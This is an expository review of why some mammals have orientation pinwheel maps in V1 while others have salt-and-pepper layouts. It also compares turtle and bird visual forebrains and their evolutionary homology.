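The best evidence for Najafian and colleagues' theory comes from the tree shrew. In the part of the scene that both eyes see, each hemisphere receives denser input from the eye on the opposite side of the head than from the eye on the same side. Najafian and colleagues predict that only the opposite eye should produce a clear map, and all published orientation maps in tree shrews come from stimulating that eye. The ratio theory predicts the reverse, because the ratio of cortex to retina is lower for the opposite eye. This is a particularly good test because it compares two eyes of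 the same animal, so ancestry is the same for both. The rabbit, which has no map, also fits the theory. It has more ganglion cells than the cat but a much smaller visual thalamus.

We can get a feel for the species differences from figures compiled by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Orientation Maps*. Multiplying the width of a V1 receptive field by the amount of cortex per degree of the scene gives the distance one can move across V1 before receptive fields stop overlapping:

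| Species | Receptive field | Cortex per degree | Cortex viewing the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 4.0° | 0.03 mm | 0.12 mm |
| Cat | 1.0° | 1.90 mm | 1.9 mm |
| Macaque | 0.2° | 18.18 mm | 3.6 mm |

Column spacing is about 1.1 mm in the cat and 0.7 mm in the macaque, so a full set of orientations fits easily within the region of cortex that responds to one point in the scene. In a mouse, a full set would fit only if the columns were tiny. With cat-sized columns, a mouse could detect vertical edges only in one part of the scene and horizontal edges only in another.

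The agouti seems to have enough cortex for a map, although it lacks one. V1 in one hemisphere has an area of 320 mm² and covers at most about half of the visual sphere, or 20,600 square degrees, which gives an average of at least about 0.12 mm of cortex per degree. The agouti's receptive fields average about 6.2 degrees, so nearly 0.8 mm of cortex responds to the same point. This is a rough estimate, but it exceeds the lemur's column spacing of 0.54 mm.

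This narrows the ways in which Najafian and colleagues could be right, but it does not refute them, because their theory concerns thalamic fibres rather than cortical area. Ibbotson and Jung show a closely related result, that species with fewer than about 2,000 thalamic fibres per mm² of V1 have maps and species with more lack them. (A species with fewer fibres per mm² can still sample the scene more densely, because it has much more cortex for each point.) Across the species they plot, V1 area grows roughly as the number of thalamic neurons to the power 1.23, so a larger V1 has fewer fibres per mm². If the agouti followed this curve, its large V1 would have a low fibre density, and it should have a map. Since it has none, its thalamus must be unusual for its V1 if the theory is right. Ibbotson and Jung had no fibre density for the agouti, so a count would be very useful.

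Sorting by ON and OFF is evidently not enough to make a map. In tree shrews, the arrangement of ON and OFF inputs predicts both the preferred orientation of cells and the layout of the map, according to Schmidt and Wolf. But Tring and colleagues found ON and OFF patches in mouse V1, which has no such map. The patches' median areas, 5,750 μm² for ON and 8,520 μm² for OFF, correspond to circles about 0.09 and 0.10 mm across. That is close to the 0.12 mm of mouse cortex that views one point, so moving from an ON patch to an OFF patch also means moving to a largely different part of the scene. Tring and colleagues suspect that the mouse patches reflect places in the scene where one type of input outnumbers the other, which would require no active sorting.

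### Central and peripheral vision

Ibbotson and Jung measured how concentrated ganglion cells are in the retina using the central-to-peripheral ratio, which is the cells' peak density divided by their density at the retina's edge. Every species they examined with a ratio below 4 lacked a map, and every species above 7 had one. They suggest that a retina with a high ratio sends more fibres to the thalamus, which enlarges V1 disproportionately and leaves room for similar cells to cluster.

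In early 2020, before anyone had imaged a wallaby's V1, they pointed out that two theories made opposite predictions about it. One predicted a map because the wallaby's ratio is 20, and the other predicted no map because its V1 has 3.5 million cells. Jung and colleagues found the map's pinwheels two years later. The mouse lemur, with a ratio of 22, and the agouti, with 2.9, also fit the ratio theory. The ratio is the only one of these retinal measures that is consistent with all three animals.

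| Species | Map? | Cells in V1 | V1 area ÷ retina area | Central ÷ peripheral density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | Yes | Over 30 million | – | 60 |
| Cat | Yes | Over 30 million | – | 36 |
| Mouse lemur | Yes | – | 0.4 | 22 |
| Wallaby | Yes | 3.5 million | – | 20 |
| Ferret | Yes | 7.6 million | – | 11 |
| Tree shrew | Yes | 8 million | 0.6 | Just under 8 |
| Rabbit | No | Nearly 6 million | – | Below 4 |
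| Agouti | No | 12 million | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| Gray squirrel | No | Below 3 million | – | Below 4 |
| Mouse | No | Below 3 million | – | Below 4 |

The measurements are crude because Ibbotson and Jung read densities off published contour maps and, where a map did not reach the edge of the retina, halved the value of the outermost contour. This shouldn't matter for a lemur or a macaque, but it could for a tree shrew.

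A bigger worry is that a higher ratio doesn't consistently go with a higher pinwheel density. Ibbotson and Jung suggested that the ratio might also determine this density, and the two do rise together among cats and three primates. But the tree shrew has the lowest ratio of any species with a map and the most densely packed pinwheels, at 9.4 per mm², while the cat has a ratio of 36 and only 3 pinwheels per mm². If a central bias produces maps by enlarging V1, one would expect a stronger bias to have some consistent effect on those maps.

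### Neuron density

Schmidt and Wolf also consider the number of neurons beneath each square millimetre of V1. When rodents evolve larger brains, their cortex expands faster than their neuron count, so large rodents have fewer neurons per square millimetre. Dividing the agouti's 12 million cells by 320 mm² gives about 37,500 per mm². The same calculation gives 75,000 for the rabbit and 133,000 for the tree shrew. Wang and colleagues list 86,600 for the mouse, 99,200 for the cat and 243,000 for the macaque.

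A density threshold between the mouse and the cat would classify all six species correctly, but such a precise cutoff is suspect because those two differ by only 15% and the figures come from different studies. The wallaby could also be a counterexample. It has 3.5 million cells, so its V1 would have to be 35 mm² or less to match the cat's density. That would make its V1 smaller than the mouse lemur's, even though its brain is the size of a cat's. Either the cell count is an underestimate or a map doesn't require high density.

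Schmidt and Wolf separate the layouts more cleanly by comparing density with body size. But rodents and primates are already known to differ in how density relates to body size, so this measure nearly amounts to a test of whether the animal is a rodent.

### Why eleven species are not eleven data points

The central-to-peripheral ratio has the same weakness. Jung and colleagues plot it for eleven species, of which five lack maps: the mouse, rat, gray squirrel, agouti and rabbit. If we dealt out the eleven ratios at random, the chance that the five lowest would all go to those five animals is

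$$\frac{1}{\binom{11}{5}} = \frac{1}{462} \approx 0.002$$

which looks like strong evidence. But the calculation assumes that each species acquired its retina and its cortex independently. All five belong to Glires, the group of rodents and rabbits. If their common ancestor had both an even retina and a salt-and-pepper cortex, the five animals may have inherited the combination, and it tells us about one evolutionary event at most. Counting lineages instead of species leaves four: Glires, primates with tree shrews, carnivores, and marsupials. The chance that the one lineage without maps also has the lowest ratio is 1 in 4.

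Any other trait that sets Glires apart would predict the layout equally well. Rodents and rabbits have front teeth that never stop growing, and among these eleven species such teeth predict the layout perfectly, although they have no plausible role in building orientation maps. The retina is a much more plausible cause because it sends signals to V1, but that plausibility comes from anatomy, and the correlation adds little to it.

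Shared ancestry weakens the negative results less. A theory that claims a universal threshold fails if one agouti and one lemur fall on the wrong sides of that threshold, however many relatives either has. A supporter can still say that the quantity matters outside Glires and that Glires lack something else, but then most of the species without maps no longer count as evidence for the theory.

To separate the effect of the retina from that of ancestry, researchers need a species whose retina differs from its relatives', either a rodent with a strong central bias or an animal outside Glires without one. The fruit bat, with a ratio of 4.5, comes fairly close to the second. Ibbotson and Jung also mention dogs. Short-nosed breeds such as pugs have a concentrated central area, while long-nosed breeds such as greyhounds have a horizontal band of dense cells much like a rabbit's. Comparing their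 maps would test the effect of the retina within one species, but Ibbotson and Jung think public objections to research on dogs probably make the experiment impossible.

Membership in Glires predicts the layout of every mammal examined so far, but doesn't explain how the layout arises. Jung and colleagues suggest that early Glires may have lost or switched off genes for long-range horizontal axons, which connect distant columns in animals with maps. This would fit the proposal by Kaschube and colleagues that networks dominated by long-range interactions organise themselves into the common pinwheel design. Another possible cause is the size of astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that influence nearby synapses. In the simulations of *The influence of astrocytes on the width of orientation hypercolumns*, the map broke up as the reach of the astrocytes shrank. Schmidt and Wolf note that this theory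 correctly predicted a salt-and-pepper layout in the agouti, because rodents of any size have small astrocytes. However, the theory rests on few measurements, and because it relies on a trait specific to rodents, a correct prediction for one more rodent adds little support.

### What development shows

Changing what a young animal sees mostly doesn't change its layout. Ferret V1 already has patches of coordinated activity before the eyes open, and the 2026 review reports that these patches partly predict the adult map. Animals reared in the dark keep a rudimentary map with weakly tuned cells. In kittens that see only one orientation, that orientation can take up to twice as much cortex as the perpendicular one, but the columns remain. Experience therefore affects how sharp the map is and how the orientations divide the space, but it doesn't explain why a cat has columns and a mouse does not.

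Input can still matter without vision, because the retina is active before the eyes open. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur tested the influence of input in 2000 by redirecting the visual input of newborn ferrets into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex developed groups of cells with similar orientation preferences, although the map was less orderly than in a normal V1. So these groups can form without a program specific to V1, and input strongly influences how a piece of cortex organises itself.

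But both the input and the cortex came from a ferret, so the experiment fits two views equally well: ferret retinas provide the right input, or ferret cortex forms patches from whatever input it receives. The second view has some direct support. In work cited by the 2026 review, young ferret cortex turned unstructured input into regularly spaced patches of activity, and its spontaneous patterns survived a temporary shutdown of the retina or the thalamus. However, thalamic input could have influenced the cortex earlier, which would also explain these results. Rerouting the visual input of a mouse or rat wouldn't settle the question either. A decisive test would require an animal with a cat's thalamus and a mouse's cortex. No one can make such an animal, but Najafian and colleagues describe similar chimeras and predict that the thalamus would determine the outcome.

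In ferret V1, neighbouring synapses on a dendrite, a branch where a neuron receives input, tend to prefer similar orientations, while in mice they tend to have overlapping receptive fields. Kirchner and Gjorgjieva (2021), in *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites*, reproduced both patterns with a single learning rule, in which nearby synapses that are active together strengthen each other and out-of-step synapses weaken. To switch between the patterns, they changed only the size of the receptive fields and the amount of cortex per degree of the scene.

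The table of cortical distances above shows why this could work. A dendrite reaches roughly 0.15 mm. In the cat, which resembles the ferret in this respect, all cells within that distance respond to nearly the same point in the scene, so the ones that fire together are those with the same preferred orientation. In the mouse, cells within that distance can respond to different parts of the scene, so whether two inputs fire together depends mainly on whether their receptive fields overlap. Synaptic clustering can therefore differ between species even if their synapses learn in the same way. The model makes it more credible that the same is true of pinwheels, but does not show it.

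### Growing a map in a model

Wang and colleagues tried to get both layouts from one simulated cortex. It has 4,900 excitatory and 1,225 inhibitory neurons on a grid, and they communicate with brief impulses as real neurons do. Each excitatory neuron views a patch of 16 × 16 pixels from natural images, and neighbouring patches overlap by $\varepsilon$ pixels along each side. Connections between excitatory neurons change according to

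$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto y_i x_j - y_i^2 w_{ij}$$

where $x_j$ and $y_i$ are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons. The first term strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, and the second keeps the weights from growing without limit.

The model developed a salt-and-pepper layout when the overlap was 9 pixels, and pinwheels when it was above about 10. Neurons that receive input from nearly the same pixels fire together, strengthen their connections and gradually come to prefer the same orientation. The pinwheel density was 3.18 per hypercolumn, close to the macaque's. More overlap produced wider columns and fewer pinwheels.

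The link to real species is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues compared the model's overlap with anatomical estimates for the mouse, cat and macaque, and fitted a straight line through the three points. On that line, a model overlap of 9 pixels out of 16, or 56%, corresponds to a real overlap of about 97%. Taken literally, this means neighbouring mouse neurons overlap far more than the model needs for pinwheels. A model neuron may instead stand for many real ones, with its neighbours correspondingly further away. That is a reasonable reading, but under it the model explains how overlap could produce a map, not where a given species should fall.

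Margalit and colleagues' topographic network, known as TDANN, takes a more direct route. It is an image network whose units have fixed positions on a simulated cortical sheet, and training minimises, in outline,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\Big[1-\mathrm{corr}\Big(r_{ij},\ \frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\Big)\Big]$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the similarity of two units' responses and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The second term rewards the network for giving nearby units similar responses, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts relative to the visual task. An early layer develops pinwheels. This shows that a general demand for local similarity can produce them and that nobody has to specify the pattern. But the demand itself comes from the researchers, so the network can't explain why a squirrel's cortex would be without it.

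### Does the layout change what V1 can compute?

If we could move every neuron in V1 to a new place while keeping all its connections and their timing, V1 would respond to images exactly as before. A layout can therefore affect vision only indirectly. For example, long connections are slow and use a lot of resources, so a cortex has fewer of them.

Wang and colleagues report three advantages for pinwheels in their model: lower wiring cost, sparser activity and more reliable responses. However, they calculate wiring cost as the sum of $1/w_{ij}$ over all connections, not from the connections' lengths, so doubling every weight halves the cost without moving any neurons. They divide the entropy of the connection strengths by this cost and call the result information-cost efficiency. The entropy measures how varied the weights are, not how much information the neurons carry about an image. The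 efficiency result therefore provides little support for the wiring-length theory.

On a sparseness scale from 0 (all neurons respond equally) to 1 (a single neuron responds), the pinwheel network scored about 0.74 and the salt-and-pepper network about 0.25. In recordings, macaques scored 0.67 and mice 0.36. To test reliability, the team showed each network the same image ten times with different random noise and measured how similar each neuron's impulses were across presentations. Neurons in the pinwheel networks were more consistent.

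These differences between the networks are real, but the layout may not cause them. The team produced the two layouts by changing how much the neurons' inputs overlap. Neurons in the pinwheel network receive input from nearly the same pixels as their neighbours and can reinforce each other's responses, which would make them more reliable in any layout. A fairer test would give both networks the same overlap and vary only the limits on connection length.

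There is also evidence that V1 can perform at least one important computation without a map. In some models, complex cells get their tolerance for shifts by combining neighbouring cells with the same preferred orientation, which would be awkward without a map. Yet mice, rats and squirrels have complex cells but no map. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity across species* (Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues, 2022) shows how this is possible, using a model in which a second layer takes the strongest response from small groups of simple cells. Grouping cells with the same stencil at neighbouring positions in the image produced complex cells without a map. Grouping cells with different stencils at one position produced a map without complex cells. Using both kinds of group produced complex cells and a map together.

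## Reptile and bird forebrains: ancestry, wiring and visual features

Every mammal discussed so far inherited V1 from the same ancestor, so the differences between them arose within one kind of tissue. Reptiles and birds are more distant relatives. All three groups are amniotes, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. Comparing their forebrains can show whether inherited tissue still detects the same features after that much time, and whether tissue of a different origin can come to detect them too.

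### The three-layered cortex of turtles and lizards

V1 is part of the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex. Its likely counterpart in turtles and lizards is the dorsal cortex, which has three layers. *Glutamatergic pathways in the brains of turtles* describes the turtle's as a broad outer layer, a thin middle layer packed with cell bodies, and a thin inner layer. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, extend dendrites into the outer layer, where they meet incoming fibres.

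Several of the dorsal cortex's connections resemble those of V1. Visual signals reach the dorsal cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus of the thalamus, and the dorsal cortex sends fibres back to that nucleus and to the optic tectum, the reptilian version of the superior colliculus. A second, longer route runs from the tectum through another part of the thalamus to the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large mass of tissue that bulges into the brain's fluid-filled cavity, and from there to the dorsal cortex.

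Sensory fibres arrive at the surface of a three-layered cortex but enter the neocortex from below, as Klingler (2017) describes in *Development and Organization of the Evolutionarily Conserved Three-Layered Olfactory Cortex*. A fibre that runs along the surface can contact the dendrites of many pyramidal cells in a row. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* treats this as the ancestral arrangement and the vertical columns of the neocortex as a later development. The difference should matter for vision, because with surface fibres a signal from one point in the scene reaches a long strip of cortex, and each cell along the strip receives signals from many points.

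The evidence that the dorsal cortex and the neocortex share an origin comes largely from embryos. Both grow from the dorsal part of the pallium, the upper wall of the embryonic forebrain. The dorsal ventricular ridge was long another candidate for the neocortex's counterpart because it also processes sight, touch and hearing, but it grows from the ventral pallium. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon and deep homology* reports that researchers increasingly favour the dorsal cortex.

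### Which cells match

Cells that originate in the same place in the embryo don't necessarily correspond in the adult. To compare the adult cells directly, Tosches, Yamawaki and colleagues (2018) measured which genes were active in individual neurons of a turtle and a lizard, in *Evolution of pallium, hippocampus, and cortical cell types revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*. They captured each cell in a microscopic water droplet and sequenced its messenger RNA (Max Planck Society, *Tracing cerebral cortex evolution*, 2018). They grouped cells with similar gene activity into types, used marker genes to locate each type in the brain, and looked for mammalian types with similar gene activity.

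Reptiles have the main classes of inhibitory neuron known from mammals, including the cells that produce the signalling molecule somatostatin, so these classes probably existed in the common ancestor. *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* lists several kinds of supporting cell that also match. The team found excitatory neurons that correspond to those of the mammalian hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, but the rest of the reptilian cortex did not correspond as clearly to the neocortex.

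Inhibitory neurons are born below the pallium and migrate into it, so they would resemble their mammalian counterparts whichever part of the pallium they ended up in. This makes the inhibitory match weaker evidence about the dorsal cortex. Excitatory neurons are born in the pallium itself, so they are more informative about where the neocortex came from.

Tosches and colleagues concluded that the neocortical layers consist of new excitatory neuron types, which arose when older gene programs diversified. On this view, no mammalian layer has an exact counterpart in reptiles, though the deep layers come closest. The neurons that send signals out of the neocortex sit mainly in layers 5 and 6, and the turtle cells most like them lie in the upper half of the middle layer. *A hypothesis for the evolution of the upper layers of the neocortex* proposes that the dorsal cortex corresponds only to the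 deep layers. Layers 2 to 4 would then be a mammalian addition, built by reusing the developmental program of the olfactory cortex.

If that is right, reptiles lack a counterpart to layer 4, where most thalamic input enters V1. There is a little evidence against this. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, found that a gene that marks the neurons receiving thalamic input in mice is also active in the deep part of the gecko's dorsal cortex. But this is only one gene, and the same gene is often active in unrelated cell types.

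### Reptile-like cells in the mouse

Mammals also have three-layered cortex, in the hippocampus and in the piriform cortex, which processes smell. In *Single-cell genomics of the mouse olfactory cortex reveals contrasts with neocortex*, Zeppilli, Gurrola and colleagues (2025) compared the piriform cortex of adult mice with the neocortex, then with data from turtles, lizards and salamanders. For each cell, they measured which genes were active and which stretches of DNA were open for use. They report that the piriform neurons resembled the cortical neurons of the other animals more than they resembled neurons of the mouse's own neocortex.

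Excitatory cells fell into distinct types in the neocortex, but their profiles varied continuously in the piriform cortex. Many piriform neurons looked immature, and some differed between laboratory mice and wild-derived mice.

The resemblance between the mouse piriform cortex and the turtle's cortex supports the idea that the neocortex is the unusual region. If the neocortex changed a great deal and the other regions changed little, the piriform cortex will look more like a turtle's cortex than like the neighbouring neocortex, even with no special link between mouse smell and reptile vision. This explanation fits the data better than the remark by Alexander Fleischmann, who led the work, that mammals carry "a piece of lizard brain" (Carney Institute for Brain Science, *The reptile brain is real*). The result does not make the piriform cortex the counterpart of the dorsal cortex, since the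 piriform cortex grows from a different part of the pallium.

Cell numbers may be part of what changed. Mammals produce more cortical neurons through intermediate progenitors, cells that come from stem cells and divide again. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* found no intermediate progenitors with the usual marker gene in developing turtles, but did find other dividing cells away from the brain's inner surface.

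### What the turtle's visual cortex responds to

Neurons in mammalian V1 have small receptive fields, but Julien Fournier and colleagues found in 2018 that most neurons in the turtle's dorsal cortex respond to stimuli almost anywhere in the visual field of the opposite eye. *How turtles analyze their visual environment* (Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, 2018) reports that the thalamic fibres lack the point-to-point mapping known in mammals, so the cortex has no clear retinotopy. In separate recordings, Pobst, Wright and colleagues also found large receptive fields, which had an intricate internal structure but no preference for a direction of movement (*The turtle visual system mediates a complex spatiotemporal transformation*, 2018).

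A cell that responds everywhere seems useless for locating anything. Yet the Max Planck researchers could work out where a stimulus was, and which stimulus it was, from a few tens of neurons recorded together. Each neuron responds slightly more strongly at some positions than at others, and these small differences add up. Suppose that each neuron's average response differs between two positions by a fraction $\delta$ of its trial-to-trial noise, and that the noise is independent across neurons. The best weighted sum of $n$ neurons then separates the positions by

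$$d' = \delta\sqrt{n}$$

standard deviations. With $\delta=0.3$, an invented but modest value, one neuron identifies the position correctly 56% of the time, and 40 neurons together manage 83%. Noise that the neurons share would lower the second figure.

The turtle's cortex encodes position in combinations of cells, though hardly any single cell detects it. Comparing single cells between a turtle and a mouse would therefore not reveal the match, but a regression over many cells could.

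Turtles have orientation-selective cells, as mice and cats do, but at a different stage of visual processing, in the retina. The dorsal cortex, the part of the turtle's brain most closely related to V1, seems to lack them. *View-invariant representations in ancestral cortex* (Becker, Leberstein and Shein-Idelson, 2025) describes the neurons that Fournier and colleagues recorded there as tuned to neither position nor orientation.

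The wiring plausibly explains this, because a cell that sums inputs from across the scene averages away the small offsets between light and dark that make a V1 cell prefer one angle. The same reasoning would explain why the dorsal cortex resembles olfactory cortex, which also has little topographic mapping. Smells have no left or right side to preserve, so a cortex that combines widely scattered inputs suits them. It is less clear what a turtle gains from processing a scene this way.

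### Unexpected positions and moving eyes

When Fournier and colleagues repeatedly stimulated one position in anaesthetised turtles, the cortical response to that position weakened while responses to other positions stayed strong. The thalamic cells showed no such effect. Lesion studies had also implicated the dorsal cortex in getting used to repeated stimuli. Becker and colleagues therefore asked whether awake turtles show the same adaptation, and what happens to it when they look around.

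The experiment used an oddball design, which repeats one stimulus and occasionally changes it. A white triangle appeared on a black screen for two seconds at a time, with five-second gaps. In about one in ten trials, it appeared outside its usual "standard" position. Velcro held the turtle's shell to a pedestal, but the turtle could move its head freely. A flexible probe with 32 electrodes recorded the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of many cells near each electrode.

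The responses varied in shape from turtle to turtle, so the team did not simply measure their height. They used principal component analysis to find the waveform that accounted for most of the variation within a session, and scored each trial by how much of that waveform it contained. For a group of trials $X$, they then computed

$$z_X = \frac{m_X-m_{\text{standard}}}{s}$$

where $m$ is the average score of a group and $s$ is the spread of averages obtained by shuffling the trial labels. In 28 of 50 sessions, the unexpected positions gave a $z$ above 2, which one or two sessions would reach by chance. Ten of the 11 turtles had at least one such session.

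Three controls help rule out simpler explanations. The first ten trials of a session, when no position was yet familiar, also produced strong responses. The first standard trial after an oddball did not produce a strong response, so a change of position alone was not enough. When the team showed all positions equally often, the differences between positions were too small to account for the effect. A more natural version of the experiment, with a turtle's head emerging from a picture of the animals' home pond, gave the same result in three more turtles.

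To find out where the turtles were looking, the team filmed their heads from above and, in some sessions, their eyes with small head-mounted cameras. Infrared mirrors let the cameras film the pupils without blocking the turtles' view. The eyes did not turn to cancel the head movements, so the triangle fell on different parts of the retina from trial to trial. Across 23 sessions from eight turtles, responses were similar whether the head pointed more than 15 degrees to the left or to the right, and oddballs still produced the larger response. Twelve sessions with eye tracking, from three turtles, gave the same result.

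Becker and colleagues conclude that the adaptation follows the triangle's position in the outside world and not its position on the retina. In mammals, such independence of gaze is known from areas several stages beyond V1. But a retinal explanation is harder to exclude than they suggest. The triangle's sides were 9 cm long and the screen was about 15 cm away, so the triangle spanned roughly

$$2\arctan\left(\frac{4.5}{15}\right)\approx 33^\circ$$

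of the visual field. By the time a session was well under way, the standard triangle had fallen on a wide region of the retina, and all of that region could have adapted. The team anticipated this and looked at the first trial from each new head angle, which should then give a fresh, strong response. It did not. However, they counted an angle as new if it differed from all earlier ones by only 5 degrees, and after a shift that small the new image overlaps most of the old one.

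A better test would use oddball trials in which the turtle's gaze happens to place the new position on the part of the retina where the standard normally falls. The response should be weak if the adaptation is retinal and strong if it is to places in the world. The existing data may contain too few such trials, since each session has only about 20 oddballs.

The study also has smaller limitations. The gaze analysis used only sessions in which the oddball effect was already significant, which biases the comparison with head angle in favour of the oddball effect. The turtle's shell never moved, so the experiment cannot distinguish a position in the room from a position relative to the turtle's body. The team also recorded too few impulses from single cells to analyse them statistically, so it is unclear which neurons carry the signal or whether some of it is computed elsewhere.

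Across 27 sessions from nine turtles, turning the head produced weaker activity than the appearance of a single triangle, even one in the expected place, although turning the head changes the image across the whole retina. The cortex may predict how the scene will shift when the turtle moves, as Becker and colleagues suggest, or the brain may weaken its visual responses during movement.

### Did the ancestor's cortex work this way?

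Becker and colleagues infer that the earliest amniotes already had a cortex that computed independently of gaze, and that the small, local receptive fields of V1 evolved later. The turtle's cortex is simpler than ours, but turtles have been evolving for as long as mammals since the two lineages split. Turtles also differ from other reptiles. A thickened region of the pallium extends far along the turtle's brain but is confined to the front in geckos.

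Birds are the natural comparison because they are more closely related to turtles than mammals are. The avian counterpart of the dorsal cortex is the wulst, or hyperpallium, which is retinotopic in the zebra finch. If the common ancestor of the three groups had a retinotopic map, a single loss in the turtles' lineage would explain the difference, whereas without one, mammals and birds must each have gained a map separately. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces sensory and motor maps in the pallium back to the earliest vertebrates, which also favours an ancestor with a map.

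Counting evolutionary changes doesn't settle the question here, just as it didn't for pinwheels. *Development of subdomains in the medial pallium of Xenopus laevis* raises the possibility that the ancestor's pallium was organised more like an amphibian's, so the ancestor may not have had much of a cortex. If anything, though, the comparative evidence leans against a late origin for local receptive fields.

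There is less evidence on gaze independence, because researchers have looked for it in the dorsal cortex of only one reptile. Mark Shein-Idelson, who led the turtle experiments, says in Tel Aviv University's *Turtles and the Origins of the Visual Brain* that the ability could be ancient or could have evolved separately in the two lineages. Recordings from geckos would help, as would recordings from the avian hyperpallium with the same experimental design.

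Becker and colleagues also argue that the turtle challenges hierarchical models, in which the brain builds such invariance over many stages from simple local detectors. The dorsal cortex is an early stage in that it receives thalamic input directly. But it also receives signals by the longer route through the tectum and the ridge, and these could supply much of what such invariance requires. *Visual Pathways Serving Motion Detection in the Mammalian Brain* reports that neurons in the related mammalian pathway have receptive fields covering practically the whole visual field of one eye, with no retinotopy, which would suit them to this role. Silencing the ridge in an awake turtle would show whether the dorsal cortex can produce the oddball effect without it.

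V1 may also be the wrong area to compare with the dorsal cortex. In turtles, the dorsal cortex adjoins and connects with the medial cortex, the counterpart of the hippocampus. Becker and colleagues liken the dorsal cortex's responses to those of mammalian areas near the hippocampus. If the whole neocortex descends from something like the dorsal cortex, V1 is only one of its many descendants, and another area may have kept more of the original function.

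### Birds: similar features in different tissue

Birds have good vision but no layered neocortex. Their pallium consists mostly of clusters of cells, and they process much of their visual information in a region of it called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Part of this ridge, the entopallium, receives visual signals from the tectum through the thalamus and contains neurons tuned to orientation, colour and motion. Pigeons can recognise familiar objects from new viewpoints, though usually less well as the views become less familiar.

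Embryonic origin therefore does not predict orientation tuning in these two groups. The turtle's dorsal cortex has the same embryonic origin as V1 but apparently lacks orientation tuning, while the bird entopallium has orientation tuning despite its different origin.

In mammals, reptiles and birds, thalamic fibres contact one set of pallial neurons, which pass signals to a second set that combines them, and a third set sends the result out of the pallium. Researchers have long disputed whether this similarity was inherited from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tested this by studying when each set of neurons is born. They injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Cells that stop dividing soon afterwards and become neurons keep the label, so their final positions show what the neurons born at that time become.

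| Circuit | Embryonic origin | Which neurons are born first |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal pallium | Those sending signals out |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal pallium | Those sending signals out |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal pallium | No fixed order |
| Gecko ridge | Ventral pallium | Those receiving thalamic input |
| Chick ridge | Ventral pallium | Those receiving thalamic input |

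The match between gecko and mouse in the second row supports the view that the dorsal cortex and neocortex are related, but the gecko data come from only eight embryos, too few for statistics. The hyperpallium's origin is also consistent with a relationship to the neocortex, yet its birth order is different. Birth order can evidently change within a structure whose ancestry most researchers accept, so it is a less reliable guide to the ancestry of the ridge.

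The team then sequenced early-born neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice, and sorted equal numbers from the two species into joint clusters by gene activity. In four of the six excitatory clusters, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. None of the four inhibitory clusters was that one-sided. Some mismatch was to be expected, because the earliest-born neurons have different functions in the two animals. But the chick neurons also did not match the gene combinations typical of either the upper or the deep layers of the mouse cortex.

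One excitatory type did resemble certain neurons in the deep layers of the mouse cortex. It lies mainly in the mesopallium, a neighbouring region that combines signals from other parts of the pallium. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, using atlases covering the chicken, the mouse and non-avian reptiles. Hippocampal excitatory neurons were similar across the groups, but most other excitatory neurons had diverged.

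Two cells can switch on the same genes by different means, so comparing active genes can miss differences in how those genes are controlled. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) therefore compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control in which cells a gene is active. They trained neural networks to recognise each cell type's enhancer code, the combination of sequence features typical of its enhancers, and compared these codes across species. Inhibitory neurons and supporting cells had very similar codes in birds and mammals, so they are alike in how their genes are controlled as well as in which genes are active.

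Zaremba and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that excitatory cells can converge. In the chicken, neurons of the hyperpallium and of the nidopallium, a part of the ridge, start out in different embryonic zones and become more alike late in development. Cells in birds and mammals could converge in the same way, so similar gene activity in adults does not by itself show that a cell type was inherited from a common ancestor.

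Rueda-Alaña and colleagues favour convergence for the sensory circuits as a whole, but acknowledge that their methods cannot rule out inheritance. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that inherited circuits must develop in the same way. Other researchers count cells as homologous if their gene activity matches, wherever they come from. The team also cites a difference in Cajal-Retzius cells, early neurons that help organise the mammalian cortex, which they did not find in the chick pallium. That difference is now less certain, because *Evolution of Cajal-Retzius Cells in Vertebrates*, which draws on data from chickens, salamanders, zebrafish and skates, includes these cells among the types that vertebrates share.

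The team also simulated randomly connected networks, adding neurons in the order they are born in the mouse or the chick, and found that both networks could end up with similar spontaneous activity. This adds little, because the finished state of a randomly connected network doesn't depend on the order in which its neurons were added. Suitable connection strengths are enough to produce the match, whatever the evolutionary pressures were.

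Whether the similarity is inherited may depend on the level compared, as with bat and bird wings. The inhibitory cell types and many of the gene programs are very probably inherited, while the excitatory circuits of the ridge and the neocortex look more as if they evolved separately using those parts. However, none of the gene studies measured what the cells respond to. Pigeons and turtles both have orientation-selective cells in the retina, so the entopallium may receive signals that are already partly tuned, and its orientation tuning could have an older origin than its circuit.

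## Ecological niche and training task

Cats and networks trained on photographs both develop edge detectors, although they share no ancestor. Image statistics explain this match fairly well, but they explain features that appear later in visual processing less well. At those later stages a system can't keep all the information it receives, and what an animal keeps may depend on its ecological niche, which includes where it lives, what it can sense and what it has to do to survive. The nearest equivalent for a network is its training data and task.

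Researchers disagree about how much the niche matters. Some think there is a best way to represent the world, that capable systems converge on it, and that the remaining differences come from noise or incomplete learning. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Bosch, Sommers and colleagues argue that systems share features only to the extent that their senses, goals, resources and data overlap. Umwelt is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red.

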